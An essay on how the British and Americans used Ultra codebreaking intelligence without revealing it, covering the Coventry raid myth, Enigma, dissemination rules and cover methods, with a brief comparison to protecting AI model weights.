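# Using a secret advantage without revealing it: wartime codebreaking, software exploits and AI models

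## What it means to use a secret without giving it away

A secret advantage over an opponent is usually useful only when its holder acts on it, but doing so can reveal the secret. For example, British codebreakers in 1942 intercept an enemy radio message, break its cipher and read the route of a supply convoy in the Mediterranean (a message read this way is called a decrypt). The Royal Navy can now send submarines to sink the ships. But the sea is large, and if submarines keep turning up on convoy routes, the enemy may start to wonder how, conclude that someone is reading its messages, and change the cipher. By using decrypts to sink some convoys, the British would then have lost their means of finding later ones.

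Hinsley (1993), in a talk titled *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, explained how the British used decrypts to attack convoys. Harry Hinsley had worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. Before anyone attacked a ship, a British aircraft or submarine had to sight it and send a sighting signal that the Germans and Italians would intercept. Decrypts told the British where to send the patrol, but the enemy saw only that it had found a ship. The Axis came to believe that Britain had 400 submarines in the Mediterranean, when it had 25. A visible and plausible alternative explanation like this is called cover, and written rules came to require it. Cover made attacks harder to plan. Staff officers who knew of seventeen ships at sea had to choose which five to attack first, and had to arrange the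 sightings before attacking any of them.

Using a secret today is worthwhile when the gain, *g*, is greater than *p* × *V*, where *p* is the added risk of losing the secret and *V* is the value of everything it would still yield later. If the decrypts still to come are worth as much as sinking a hundred convoys, sinking one convoy is worthwhile only if it adds less than a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing access to the cipher. Cover for the action lowers *p*. Nobody in 1942 could reliably estimate *p* or *V*, however.

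An unused secret can also be lost, because the enemy may change his cipher on a routine schedule without suspecting anything. Theorists call the chance that a secret survives a period of use its stealth, and the chance that it survives a period of disuse its persistence; *p* is the difference between the two. The value *V* can also shrink while the secret stays intact. Hinsley (1992) described a case from the end of 1941 in an earlier London lecture, also titled *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*. The British had sunk so many of the ships supplying the German general Rommel in North Africa that Germany, still unaware of the codebreaking, sent more aircraft and U-boats to the Mediterranean. These neutralised the British base at Malta, and with it the value of the shipping decrypts.

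### Enigma, Ultra and what one change could cost

The Enigma was an electro-mechanical cipher machine that looked much like a typewriter. When the operator pressed a letter, current ran through a set of wired wheels and lit a lamp showing the letter to send in its place. The wheels turned as he typed, so the same letter came out differently from one keystroke to the next. Anyone with the same machine and the same starting settings could reverse the process. German security depended on those settings, which were the key. Hinsley told his Cambridge audience that the Germans expected some machines to be captured, but thought an enemy who had one would still read only a few messages, for a short time.

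Ultra was the British, later Anglo-American, name for intelligence from breaking high-grade enemy ciphers. Enigma was at its centre, but it also included the Italian machine cipher that carried messages about Mediterranean shipping and the German teleprinter ciphers that linked Berlin with its army commands. At one point the Germans were using about fifty Enigma keys, for the army, the air force, the navy, the railways and the secret service, and they changed each key every midnight. Bletchley attacked the keys with the Bombe, a machine that searched for the day's settings. To get started on the army and navy keys, Bletchley also needed captured material. It had usually broken the most urgent keys by breakfast, and the codebreakers could then read each new message on those keys as soon as they intercepted it, until midnight, when the keys changed and they had to start again.

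This daily work depended on the Enigma machine staying the same. In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats switched to an Enigma with four wheels instead of three, and Bletchley could not read their messages again until December. Hinsley did not trace the change to any British slip, but it gives some idea of what Britain stood to lose if a slip did prompt one. According to the London lecture, U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June 1941. In the second half of that year, when Bletchley was reading naval Enigma and the Admiralty was steering convoys around the U-boat patrols, the average fell to 120,000 tons. Allowing for the growing number of U-boats, the estimated saving was about a million and a half tons, or 350 ships. During the 1942 blackout most of the U-boats were off the American coast, which limited the harm to Britain, but losses on the convoy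 routes rose steeply when they returned in the autumn. Sinkings fell after Bletchley broke the four-wheel key, even though there were still more U-boats at sea.

The sequence of reading, blackout and reading again is about as close to a test as we are likely to get from one war. It is an imperfect one, because by March 1943 there were so many U-boats that convoys could no longer avoid them, and losses soared again even though decrypts were available.

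That was the loss of only one network. If the Germans had become convinced that Enigma itself was unsafe, they would have had every reason to change all of it, since the different keys ran on the same machine. Suspicion that began with a convoy off Tunisia could have lost the Allies their intelligence in the Atlantic, Italy and France. The War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944), which governed the American and British use of Ultra in the Pacific and Asia, warned that the enemy's countermeasures would end knowledge of his operations "on all fronts". The choice is therefore harder than the arithmetic above suggests, because the admiral who sinks the convoy gets the credit, while most of the harm from losing the cipher falls on soldiers and sailors elsewhere.

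Hinsley estimated that Ultra shortened the war in Europe by at least two years and possibly by four. This is a counterfactual guess by a man who had worked on Ultra, but even if we discount it heavily, Ultra was worth far more than any single convoy.

### Three ways to lose a secret

The War Department listed four dangers: a document falling into enemy hands, an intercepted message, a word from a prisoner, and an "ill-considered action". The first three give the enemy part of the secret directly, whereas he has to infer it from an action. The list leaves out the danger that the enemy gets hold of the secret thing itself.

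The Germans came closest to deducing the secret from British actions during the Atlantic campaign, even though for a long time there was often no attack to explain. The British were using decrypts to keep convoys away from U-boats, and the Germans noticed that they had more and more U-boats at sea but were seeing fewer and fewer convoys. According to Hinsley, this was odd enough for the Germans to hold an inquiry into whether Enigma was safe. The inquiry dropped the correct explanation after the cipher specialists said that Enigma was safe, and somebody blamed radar instead. The British had encouraged that explanation by instructing their pilots to talk, if captured and questioned, about a miraculous radar that could find a submerged U-boat from hundreds of miles away. Hinsley was recalling this half a century later, and his account includes dialogue, so the details deserve some caution.

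When a secret leaks through people or papers, the enemy needs no such reasoning to discover it. On 7 June 1942, just after the Battle of Midway, the *Chicago Tribune* ran a story about the American victory that alarmed the US Navy. American codebreakers had broken the main Japanese fleet code, and the value of that success depended on Japan not discovering it (National Security Archive, 2017). The story did not mention secret messages, but the gossip columnist Walter Winchell later did. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (2007), the Navy Secretary asked for a prosecution under the Espionage Act, and the Justice Department quietly closed the case for fear that a trial would disclose the codebreaking. On 15 August Japan changed an important fleet code, and codebreakers at Pearl Harbor believed that the newspaper had caused the change. They may have been right, but the change came ten weeks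 after the story and could also have been a routine replacement.

An insider can reveal more than a newspaper, and a cover story doesn't prevent it. The British sent the Soviet Union regular summaries drawn from Ultra, which they attributed to high-ranking German officers passing news through Switzerland. The British had reason to be careful, since they knew from Enigma that the Germans were reading Soviet ciphers. Churchill wanted to send more, while the officials responsible for Ultra wanted to send less. While they argued, around the time of the Battle of Kursk in 1943, a Soviet agent inside Bletchley was giving the decrypts themselves to the Soviet embassy in London. Hinsley said that the British learned of him only after the war.

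The simplest route is for the enemy to get access to the thing itself, and this is also the hardest to notice. From January to June 1942 the Germans read the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo. They had managed to extract a copy, as Hinsley described it, rather than breaking the cipher by analysis. This gave Rommel a good source on his opponents just as he was pushing them back towards Egypt. When a copy is stolen, the original stays in place, so the owner sees nothing missing.

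Owners of a secret also raise false alarms, as in the well-documented Lisbon affair of 1943. In April, a messenger in the Japanese embassy in Lisbon gave the OSS, the American spy service, some crumpled papers from a wastebasket. They contained a minor cipher that the US Army could already read. In July, Army codebreakers decrypted anxious messages from Tokyo, which had heard from Italian intelligence that Americans had penetrated the embassy. George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, came to believe that the OSS had caused Japan to change its military attachés' code worldwide, and that the United States had so lost the source.

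The CIA's *The Soldier-Statesman in the Secret World*, a study of Marshall and intelligence, reports that, contrary to Marshall's account, the Japanese went on using the same code and the United States lost no access. A 2008 HistoryNet article differs somewhat, saying that the Japanese did introduce a new attaché cipher, but in February 1943, weeks before the theft. It adds that Tokyo decided the Italian report was a plant, and that the Italians had probably learned of the theft by reading an American diplomatic cipher. In both versions, the codebreakers lost nothing because of the wastebasket theft. Marshall had better access to Japanese secrets than almost anyone, yet he misjudged whether he had lost a source and why.

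### Secrets that survive being known about

A broken cipher is worthless once the enemy knows it is broken. The codebreaker's advantage depends largely on the enemy's mistaken belief that the cipher is safe. The enemy can correct that mistake without learning how the codebreakers broke the cipher. Hinsley thought the necessary repairs to Enigma would have been "not easy but not impossible".

Many other secrets keep their value even when everyone knows they exist. A soft-drink company can sell its drink openly as long as competitors don't have the formula. For the Germans, the Enigma key for a given day was a secret of this sort, because knowing that there was a key didn't help the British until they had found the settings. The owner of a formula does have to worry that a competitor will buy a bottle and analyse it, and above all that someone will copy the formula. When Germany changes its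 cipher, Britain loses an advantage but Germany doesn't acquire Bletchley's skills, whereas a competitor who copies the formula can make the drink himself, and the owner can't take that knowledge back.

An AI model's weights are the same type of secret as the formula. Weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training sets and that make up the finished model. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. A company can announce and advertise its model and publish its test scores while keeping the weights to itself. Running the model to answer users' requests is called serving. Each complete running copy, called a replica, may fit on a single server or need several. A replica can handle only a limited number of requests at a time, so a company with many users runs many replicas, and each needs the full set of weights.

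Commanders in the field received Ultra decrypts, or orders based on them, while the codebreaking mostly stayed at Bletchley and a few other centres. In July 1942 the authorities let codebreakers in Cairo work on one especially valuable Enigma key to save time, which Hinsley, in his London lecture, counts among the rare exceptions to the wartime rules. A company that serves an AI model also sends out only the answers, but it has to put the weights on every machine that produces them, so more use means more copies that a thief could steal. This may make weights harder to exploit safely than a broken cipher was, or they may still be easier to use because they remain useful even when their existence is public.

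## Coventry, November 1940: what Churchill knew

Before the Germans bombed Coventry in November 1940, Winston Churchill expected the raid to hit London. No decrypt had named Coventry as the target, and the RAF acted on the warnings it had. The best-known story about protecting Ultra, that Churchill let the Germans destroy Coventry rather than show them that Britain was reading Enigma, is false. But the British did have evidence pointing to Coventry, and some of Churchill's defenders have implied that they had none.

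In *The Ultra Secret* (1974), F. W. Winterbotham, an RAF officer who had supervised the distribution of Ultra to commanders, claimed that a decrypt with the name Coventry spelled out arrived at 3 p.m. on 14 November 1940, a few hours before the raid. He said he immediately telephoned the news to one of Churchill's private secretaries in Downing Street. According to him, Churchill then decided against special measures to protect the city because they might have alerted the Germans, a decision Winterbotham thought was right. He wrote entirely from memory, without access to the official records. *Churchill let Coventry burn to protect his secret intelligence* (McIver, 2002) compares the early versions of the story.

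Anthony Cave Brown's *Bodyguard of Lies*, published the same year, says Churchill had two days' notice. William Stevenson wrote in *A Man Called Intrepid* (1976) that the German order reached Churchill within minutes. In his account, Churchill then consulted the spymaster Sir William Stephenson, the "Intrepid" of the title, who advised him not to evacuate the city because the source was too valuable to risk. These accounts disagree about when Churchill heard and who told him. R. V. Jones, an Air Ministry scientist who worked on German navigation, received copies of the decrypts at the same time as Winterbotham, and he denied that there was any such message.

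### The clues that pointed to Coventry, and to London

German bombers navigated at night by radio beams. A crew flew along one beam and used others that crossed it to judge where to release the bombs. Most crews used a system called Knickebein. A specialist unit, KG 100, used a more accurate system called X-Gerät and lit fires on the target for the other crews to bomb. The X-Gerät transmitters were named after rivers, so the British called their signals the "river" beams.

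On 10 or 11 November Bletchley broke a message setting out KG 100's radio procedures for an operation called "Moonlight Sonata". Ghost Bombers, a history website with a long study of the British files on the raid, reproduces the text. The message gives neither a date nor a city. Most of it lists code numbers for the aircraft to send: 10 for the weather at the English coast, 11 for the weather at the target, and 15 to 18 for four numbered target areas. Number 9 was "Korn", German for "grain", which the message did not explain. The message also said that KG 100 would send a tuning signal at 13:00 on the day of the operation. By listening for that signal, the British could expect a few hours' notice of the raid, but they would not learn the target from it.

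The German cover name "Korn" meant Coventry. Jones thought at the time that it described how a radar screen looked during jamming, a reasonable guess given its place in the list. Ghost Bombers' *Conclusions* suggests that somebody could have worked it out. The Germans often chose cover names with the same first letter as the place, hardly any German nouns begin with "Co", and "Ko" was the natural substitute. Few large British industrial towns have names beginning with either pair of letters. But Bletchley made the connection only on the night after the raid, and even then with a question mark. Two weeks later KG 100's commander used "Korn" in signals he sent while bombing Southampton, so the name was used less consistently than it seems in hindsight.

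By the early hours of 12 November Bletchley had broken another message, an order for the river stations to prepare for three new targets. Jones plotted the bearings and found that the targets were Wolverhampton, Birmingham and Coventry. This message had no date either, and it did not mention Moonlight Sonata. It was not unusual for Coventry to appear in such a message, as Ghost Bombers lists earlier beam instructions for targets there on fourteen dates between 12 October and 8 November.

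The plainest warning came from Max Probst, a young bomber pilot whom anti-aircraft gunners had shot down on 9 November. He told his cellmate, a British informer, that Göring was planning a "colossal raid" on Coventry and Birmingham between the 15th and the 20th. The Air Staff later dated this report to 11 November, but the interrogator's own note is dated 12 November, according to Ghost Bombers' *Misdirection*. Probst was right about Coventry, but the interrogator advised caution because Probst was an untested source and an intelligence officer had told the interrogator that same afternoon of "pretty definite information" that the target was London and the area around it.

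Air Intelligence also had a captured map from the same German air corps as the Moonlight Sonata message. The map marked areas numbered 1 to 4, all in London or elsewhere in the south-east. Because the message also referred to target areas 1 to 4, the analysts reasonably but wrongly concluded that the Germans would attack the south-east. The numbers in the message stood for parts of Coventry.

Peter Calvocoressi, who headed the air section at Bletchley, later wrote that "Ultra never mentioned Coventry". Ultra did not name the city, but it had supplied the beam bearings from which Jones identified it. Nobody seems to have connected this with the prisoner's report in time. Jones wrote that he had not seen what Probst said.

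Bletchley then could no longer break the German air force keys. It issued a report at 01:15 on 13 November and the next at 02:40 on the 15th, when Coventry was already burning. The Week's *History detective* recounts that Keith Batey, one of the codebreakers, recalled their dismay at failing to break any key in the days before the raid. The simplest objection to Winterbotham's story is that his decrypt would have arrived during this gap.

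### What Churchill read and did

On 14 November Churchill read a summary in which the Air Staff named Coventry as a possible target but thought the target was "probably in the vicinity of London". The staff added that if further information pointed to Coventry, Birmingham or elsewhere, they hoped to get instructions out in time. According to Gilbert (2008), Churchill read the summary just after midday, on returning from Neville Chamberlain's funeral. Martin Gilbert, Churchill's official biographer, worked from the Air Ministry papers and the private secretaries' diaries and letters.

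That afternoon Churchill set off for a weekend in Oxfordshire. As he left, his secretary John Martin handed him a locked box with a message from the head of the Secret Intelligence Service. He read it in the car and, at the Albert Memorial, told the driver to turn round. He told Martin that he refused to sit safely in Oxfordshire during a big raid on London. Back in Downing Street he sent the typists home before dark and ordered two younger secretaries, John Colville and John Peck, to a shelter in a disused Underground station. Churchill went up to the Air Ministry roof to watch for the bombers, but they passed London by.

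Colville wrote in his diary that day that a major air operation was coming, but that the Air Ministry was finding it difficult to determine exactly where. The diary is better evidence than anyone's memoirs, including Colville's own, because he wrote it thirty-four years before anyone made the accusation and so had no reason to prepare a defence. Churchill's decision to turn the car round also fits the diary, since it is hard to see why he would have done so if he had known that the bombers were going to Coventry.

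We don't know exactly what was in the box, because the daily briefings that survive in Churchill's files begin only in March 1941. But the report that Bletchley issued at 02:40 on the 15th survives, and Ghost Bombers examines the items in it that were relevant to the raid. Bletchley may have sent some of them to London by teleprinter hours earlier, so one of them could in principle have been Winterbotham's message. None of the items named Coventry. One gave a time when transmission on that night's target might start and added that no details of the target were available yet.

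### Cold Water

The RAF had been preparing its response since 12 November. The Air Staff named the plan "Cold Water" because it was meant to pour cold water on Moonlight Sonata. The National Archives' *“Moonlight Sonata” and Operation “Cold Water” October-November 1940* transcribes their note on the plan from Air Ministry file AIR 2/5238. The Air Staff issued the operation orders at 03:00 on 14 November, about sixteen hours before the first bombs fell. The plan had six parts, and the files show what became of each.

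- Watch German radio continuously, and jam the beams and beacons as heavily as possible. No. 80 Wing, the RAF's jamming unit, did this. Its commander, Group Captain Addison, had warned on 8 November that X-Gerät would be "a stiffer problem" than Knickebein for his few jammers, as Ghost Bombers' *Disruption* relates, and so it proved. Jones later explained that KG 100 had stopped relying on a man listening to the signal and was using an automatic receiver that accepted only a narrow band, so the jamming had no effect. Addison called the work technically successful, but thought it had probably made little difference on so clear a night.

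- Send bombers to patrol over the airfields of the two German air fleets. The Germans counted about 150 British aircraft that night and bombs on 22 airfields, but reported no great effect, according to Ghost Bombers.

- Attack Vannes and Saint-Léger, the airfields that the Air Staff believed KG 100 was using. At Saint-Léger many of the bombs fell on a decoy site, and a German crew whose aircraft was waiting to leave for Coventry took off anyway. At Vannes the RAF damaged two aircraft and the wireless station. By then it was nearly three in the morning, and KG 100 had lit its fires hours before.

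- Bomb the beam transmitters near Cherbourg. Two Whitley bombers flew up the beam until the signal cut out, which told the crews that they were directly above the aerials, and then released their bombs. One row of bombs fell across a Knickebein transmitter. It went silent for the rest of the night and so did the river stations, as Ghost Bombers describes, although the Germans may simply have switched them off for fear of more bombers. The second attack came at about nine in the evening. By that time later crews could steer by the fires.

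- Bomb a German city heavily. World War Two Daily (2016), a blog, puts the force at 82 bombers against Berlin and other targets, with unusually heavy losses. This was retaliation and could not have protected anybody in Coventry that night.

- Concentrate night fighters and anti-aircraft guns against the raiders. The RAF flew 121 fighter sorties, and its pilots managed two brief combats and claimed one bomber damaged.

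From just after seven in the evening until six the next morning, 449 German aircraft dropped 503 tonnes of high explosive and 881 containers of incendiaries, according to German figures in Ghost Bombers' *Thursday 14/Friday 15 November*. The raid wrecked the city centre, reduced the medieval cathedral to a shell and severely damaged 21 important factories. The National Archives' *Coventry ‘Can Take It’* gives 508 killed and 877 seriously wounded. Other counts of the dead range from 380, in the official Fighter Command despatch printed in The London Gazette (1948), to an estimate of 568.

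When the Chief of the Air Staff demanded to know why the fighters had failed, Fighter Command explained that the problem was equipment. Ghost Bombers' *Defence* quotes the reply. The RAF had 43 Beaufighters, its newest night fighter, with its squadrons, but could get only ten into the air. Radar operators in the Beaufighters and the older Blenheims picked up eleven contacts, but only one led to a crew seeing a bomber. The glow of the engine exhaust dazzled the pilots of Hurricanes and Defiants. The moonlight was so bright that single searchlights were practically useless.

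Coventry was well supplied with guns by the standards of 1940. Churchill had ordered stronger defences for the city on 7 November, after Ernest Bevin, the Minister of Labour, complained that its existing ones were weak. According to Gilbert, Coventry had five times as many anti-aircraft guns per head as London on the night of the raid. The Air Staff also sent twelve light guns and extra barrage balloons, and added aircraft to a fighter squadron that helped defend the city. The heavy guns fired all night, and the gunners claimed to have shot down two bombers.

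Air Vice-Marshal Stevenson, who helped draw up Cold Water, had written beforehand that if the Germans put their full strength into one city, there would be serious damage and high casualties "no matter what we do".

### The afternoon of 14 November

A more careful accuser could rely on the beams instead of the 3 p.m. decrypt. According to Ghost Bombers, the British had established by 3 p.m. that the river beams were crossing over Coventry. If so, someone in the RAF knew the target about four hours before the bombs began to fall. The times in the table come from the National Archives, Gilbert and several pages of the Ghost Bombers website, including *Wednesday 13 November*, which also covers the preparations on the 14th. They are in British local time, an hour ahead of GMT.

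| 14 November | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:00 | The Air Staff issues the orders for Cold Water |
| Just after midday | Churchill reads that the target is probably near London |
| 14:00 | British listeners pick up KG 100's tuning signal, so the raid is on for that night |
| 15:00 | The RAF has established that the river beams cross over Coventry |
| Afternoon, hour uncertain | Churchill turns his car round and goes back to Downing Street |
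| 16:15 | The Air Ministry orders the RAF commands to carry out Cold Water |
| Just after 19:00 | The first bombs fall on Coventry |

It is much less clear who knew about the crossing beams. Jones understood them as well as anyone in Britain, but he recalled travelling home that evening still wondering where the raid would be. Colville's diary and Churchill's night on the roof suggest that nobody had told Downing Street either. The 16:15 order doesn't show that the Air Staff knew the target, because they had planned to start Cold Water once they heard the tuning signal, whether or not they knew it. Perhaps the signals staff didn't pass the finding on, or perhaps it was less certain at three o'clock than it looks now. Gilbert and Colville both accept that the beams eventually revealed the target, but neither says at what hour.

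If the Air Ministry did know at three, its remaining option was to warn the city. Its military measures were already prepared, and it ordered them to begin seventy-five minutes later. Moving some 238,000 people out in four hours, much of it in the blackout, was hardly possible and would have left many on the roads when the bombing started. But a partial warning might have helped. Many people had taken to sleeping outside Coventry after earlier raids, and the Germans destroyed very few public shelters. With a few hours' notice, more families could have left or taken shelter, and fire crews from other towns could have set out before the bombs cut the telephone lines.

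It is uncertain whether any such help was on its way before the raid. Gilbert describes Cold Water as a set of instructions to rush fire engines and civil defence workers to the threatened area. But all six measures in the Air Staff's note are for the RAF and the anti-aircraft guns, and Gilbert may have combined two different sets of arrangements. It is fair, to some extent, to criticise the Air Staff for concentrating on bombing airfields and planning so little for the people under attack, even though Churchill didn't know the target.

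Churchill would not have had to choose between warning Coventry and protecting Enigma, because the German navigation beams would have given him excellent cover for a warning. The RAF found where the beams crossed by listening to them directly, as the Germans were broadcasting them over England. The Germans also knew that the British were interfering with the beams. The code list in the Moonlight Sonata message included a number, 60, for crews to report interference.

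The RAF's other actions also make little sense if the aim was to hide what Britain knew. On the night of KG 100's biggest operation, it sent bombers to attack the unit's base and transmitters, which was much more likely to reveal that knowledge than a few extra fire engines heading to Coventry. The planners did reject one measure partly for secrecy, but they were protecting airborne radar. They considered sending Blenheim night fighters over the German bomber bases, but could not risk the Germans capturing the radar sets. Removing the sets would have grounded at least one squadron, possibly for days.

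The raids on Birmingham a few days after Coventry suggest that better warning would not have stopped the Coventry raid, because Britain's night defences in 1940 could not stop a large raid even when the defenders had a good idea where it was going. On 15 November, the day after the Coventry raid, Bletchley suggested that the code name "Umbrella" meant Birmingham, apparently because Chamberlain, who was famous for carrying one, had been mayor there. On the 19th, British listeners heard the tuning signal on the frequency the Germans had assigned to Umbrella. This gave them good reason to expect a raid on Birmingham that night, some hours ahead and with less guesswork than they had needed for Coventry. The raid was still very heavy. In three attacks between the 19th and the 23rd, the Germans dropped 762 tonnes of high explosive on the city.

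### Why people still believe it

When Winterbotham's book appeared, few readers could check it. The codebreaking had been an official secret until then, and the decrypts for these weeks were not available at the National Archives until 1996. John Martin, who had been in the car with Churchill, contradicted the story in a letter to *The Times* in August 1976, and Colville contradicted it in a book in 1981. Neither had much effect. Christopher Hitchens repeated the story in *The Atlantic*, and a play about the raid, staged at Coventry's Belgrade Theatre, also used it. Marc Ambinder, who wrote the article in *The Week*, had heard it from people at the top of American intelligence.

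The story also fits a real dilemma. Colville called Winterbotham's account untrue, but he wrote that everyone who handled the decrypts knew they must not arouse German suspicion for the sake of short-term advantages. Written rules later required cover before anyone acted on a decrypt, and in a few other cases caution to protect a source may have led to deaths. Someone who knew all this could easily believe that Churchill had sacrificed Coventry to protect the secret. That story is also more dramatic than one about a misread map and a lost cipher key.

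It is unclear how Winterbotham came to tell the story. He claimed to have telephoned the news himself, so he was not just repeating a rumour, but he was recalling events more than thirty years old. A message Bletchley sent him on 31 December, a few weeks after the raid, may have coloured his memory. It asked whether anyone had considered bombing the river beam stations and whether the Germans could have hit Coventry so hard without them. Ghost Bombers' *Persistence* points out that the RAF had by then been attacking the stations for six or seven weeks. Bletchley had even decrypted German reports of some of the attacks. Apparently nobody had told the codebreakers what the RAF was doing with their warnings, so they could easily have thought it was doing nothing.

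## The rules for acting on Ultra

By the spring of 1944, British and American commanders were using Ultra under common written rules. Only a few officers at each headquarters could know about the source, and they could act on a decrypt only if they had cover. The War Department regulations for the Pacific and Asia date from 10 July 1944, but a very similar set had been in force in Europe, North Africa and the Middle East since 1 April.

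The United States Communications Intelligence Board (USCIB), which oversaw American codebreaking, reviewed these rules a few years after the war, when it was considering what to share with foreign officers in NATO commands. Its review, *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, reprints the European rules and quotes at length from officers who had applied them. COMINT means intelligence from intercepted communications.

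### Who could see the decrypts

As a rule, nobody below the headquarters of an army (a force of several corps) or an equivalent air force could see Ultra. At an army headquarters it went to the commander, the chief of staff, their deputies, and the senior intelligence and operations officers. Army groups and higher headquarters could add the senior officers for planning, signals and signal intelligence. A commander who wanted anyone else to see it had to apply to Washington or London and give his reasons. In exceptional circumstances the commander of a theatre of war could give it to a single division that was operating on its own and had a secure headquarters.

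Even an officer in the right post got access to Ultra only after he had been briefed on the source and had signed a form promising to obey the rules. When he left the post he lost his access and signed again, and the War Department thought it "highly undesirable" to send him anywhere the enemy might capture him.

A person with access to Ultra could not show a decrypt to anyone, read it aloud or discuss it unless he was satisfied that the other person was also authorised. He normally read it in a room set aside for the purpose, and could not carry it outside the headquarters or mention it in a war diary. According to a visitor quoted by USCIB, about sixteen people were authorised at the Mediterranean headquarters of the British general Harold Alexander. They stayed behind after the nine o'clock staff meeting to hear a summary based on Ultra, and very few of them ever saw an original decrypt.

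### The officers who delivered them

Ultra travelled separately from other military messages. British headquarters had Special Liaison Units for it, and American headquarters in the Pacific had Special Security Officers. These men used their own ciphers to decipher each message when it arrived, took it to the authorised officers and recorded every copy. At headquarters below army group, they also collected the copies and destroyed them. Commanders at headquarters closer to the enemy had to return their messages sooner.

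The sender put the word "Ultra" inside the text of each message and enciphered it with the rest, so an eavesdropper could not use it to pick out the important traffic. According to Beesly in *The British View*, the Admiralty used the word only as a security marking on outgoing signals. Naval officers called the information itself Special Intelligence, the term also used in the American regulations.

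On 15 March 1944 George Marshall wrote to General Eisenhower, the Allied commander in Europe, to explain how American commands there would receive Ultra. British-run Special Liaison Units would deliver it. Each command would also get at least one American intelligence officer, trained at Bletchley if all went to plan. This officer would present the decrypts to the command's general, combine them with other intelligence and advise him on using them without endangering the source.

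A US Army report in the records of the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, draws on what these officers wrote after the German surrender. About twenty-eight men did the job at some point. Most had been lawyers in civilian life, and only two were regular soldiers. They worked in guarded tents, vans or trailers, under titles such as "Russian Liaison" meant to satisfy the curious. Because they were only on loan to the command, they found it easier to enforce the rules on officers who outranked them.

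The precautions slowed delivery. Army headquarters had to use one-time pads, sheets of key that a clerk uses once and then destroys. The reason was that in North Africa the enemy might have overrun a headquarters and captured a cipher machine. A team with machines could handle at least three times as many messages as a team with pads. The rule stayed in force in western Europe, where capture was much less likely, and on several occasions an army group using machines was at least as close to the front as an army using pads.

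### What a commander could do with a decrypt

Commanders had to camouflage anything they did because of Ultra, so that the enemy could not trace the action to its source. The War Department added that "momentary tactical advantage" did not justify "any risk" of exposing it. This rule is best read as stopping commanders from weighing the gain against the risk themselves, since most of the harm from losing access to Enigma traffic would fall on other fronts. Taken literally, it would have ruled out almost every use of Ultra, because no cover is perfect.

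The rules prohibited attacks on a particular ship or land target revealed by Ultra unless there had also been reconnaissance. Unlike the European regulations, the Pacific ones allowed "other suitable camouflage" as an alternative.

Briefing pilots required special care because the enemy might shoot them down and question them within hours. The briefing officer could give them only details that they needed and that the Allies might have learned in another way, such as from a reconnaissance flight. Whenever possible, he had to attribute the information to another source.

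Units too junior to receive Ultra got orders based on it. These orders could never include the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation, or the name of a ship or unit that the Allies knew only from Ultra. If the Germans captured an order with such details, they could look for the message that had contained them.

### A convoy from Reggio

The head of the Secret Intelligence Service sent Churchill regular reports on Axis shipping. History Commons catalogues a file of them from one May, evidently in 1943, the only May when the Axis was supplying an army in Tunisia. The reports include ships' names, ports and sailing dates, and where one convoy would spend the night. One report concerns three supply ships leaving Reggio for Tunisia on 5 May.

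The British needed a sighting before they attacked ships like these, so they sent an aircraft to patrol a stretch of sea the ships were due to cross, without telling the crew why. By some accounts they also sent two or three aircraft to search elsewhere, so that the crews would not wonder why a single patrol always found the enemy. Submarines, warships or bombers could attack once the crew that found the convoy had reported it by radio.

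It is harder to say how often the British actually sent the flight, because Hinsley's account of the sightings describes the rule, from memory. To test it, a historian would have to compare the decrypts with patrol logs and sinkings for each convoy.

In one popular story, five ships left Naples with supplies that the Axis badly needed in North Africa, and the British had no time to arrange for a plane to sight them. Churchill approved an attack based on Ultra alone, and the British sank all five. When the Germans became suspicious, the British sent a radio message congratulating an imaginary spy in Naples on his success, expecting the Germans to read it.

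This story could be true but is best treated as unproven. The USCIB review lists "manufactured" agents' reports among the accepted disguises, but neither it nor the NSA report mentions the message to Naples. That omission is only weak evidence against the story, because both reports deal mostly with American commands later in the war. The usual version also gives no date or ships' names that anyone could check.

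### Five ways to disguise a decrypt

USCIB grouped the wartime disguises into five types. The simplest was reconnaissance before an attack, which could be very quick. Early one morning an American air command learned from Ultra that the Germans had many vehicles in woods near Marburg. Its officers ordered a reconnaissance flight that would include the area. After the pilot came back and reported what he had seen, they redirected a squadron of fighter-bombers already nearby. According to the NSA report, the Americans claimed more than 400 vehicles destroyed by the end of the day.

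The Allies could also attribute information from a decrypt to a prisoner, an agent or some other ordinary source. In Normandy a captured German pilot said that his unit was based near a town called Essay. The American air wing that had questioned him knew of an airfield at Lessay but none at Essay, and recommended bombing Lessay. The Ultra officer at the command above it knew from decrypts that fighters were at Essay and nearby Lonrai, while the Germans had ploughed up Lessay. He had the wing's proposal dropped and a reconnaissance aircraft sent to the area the prisoner had described. It photographed the airfields at Essay and Lonrai and a third that had not yet appeared in Ultra. The Americans attacked all three the next day, and anyone investigating the raid could have attributed it to the prisoner's statement and the photographs.

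The Allies also disguised Ultra by crediting a less secret kind of interception. They called their field listening service "Y", and the Germans knew that such services existed. Y could locate a German air unit by taking bearings on its radio, but sometimes only to a small area with several airfields. Ultra identified the right one, and the Y staff then offered it as a guess to colleagues who didn't know about Ultra.

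Intelligence summaries could also include conclusions from Ultra without mentioning their source. Suppose the Allied headquarters in the Mediterranean knew from a decrypt that a particular German division was moving up to the front in Italy. If aerial photographs or a prisoner's statement also suggested the move, the staff could cite them, but the evidence had to be genuine. If they had no such evidence, they might write that the Germans had suffered heavy casualties and would probably send reinforcements, and then name five available divisions, including the one that was moving. When less secret evidence arrived, they could say which division it was.

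Finally, a commander could act on a decrypt by giving an order without a reason. When Allied aircraft were attacking towns and villages behind the German lines every day, a decrypt might reveal that a German division was gathering in one of them, and the staff would add that place to the next list of targets. The Army officers quoted by USCIB thought this needed no cover, because one more raid would not stand out. This practice seems to have broken the letter of the European rules, which required reconnaissance first.

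The US Navy passed off U-boat positions as estimates from radio bearings. Its submarine commanders in the Pacific received disguised information about their targets, often with American slang added to make it sound less like a translated Japanese message. Only one or two officers on each submarine could see it.

### How to word an order

Allied Force Headquarters' *Security of information derived from Field Intercept Sources* (1943) gave staff officers worked examples of such disguises. Eisenhower, then commander in the Mediterranean, had the order issued on 15 May. It covered messages intercepted in the field and never mentions Ultra, but the problem was much the same. The Germans knew that the Allies were listening to their radio, but not which codes the Allies could read or how much use they could make of the results.

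The order gives the example of a German regiment whose exact position the Allies knew on a particular night in February. They could only have learned it from a coded message. If the Germans found out the Allies knew this, they would change that code, and probably all the others built the same way.

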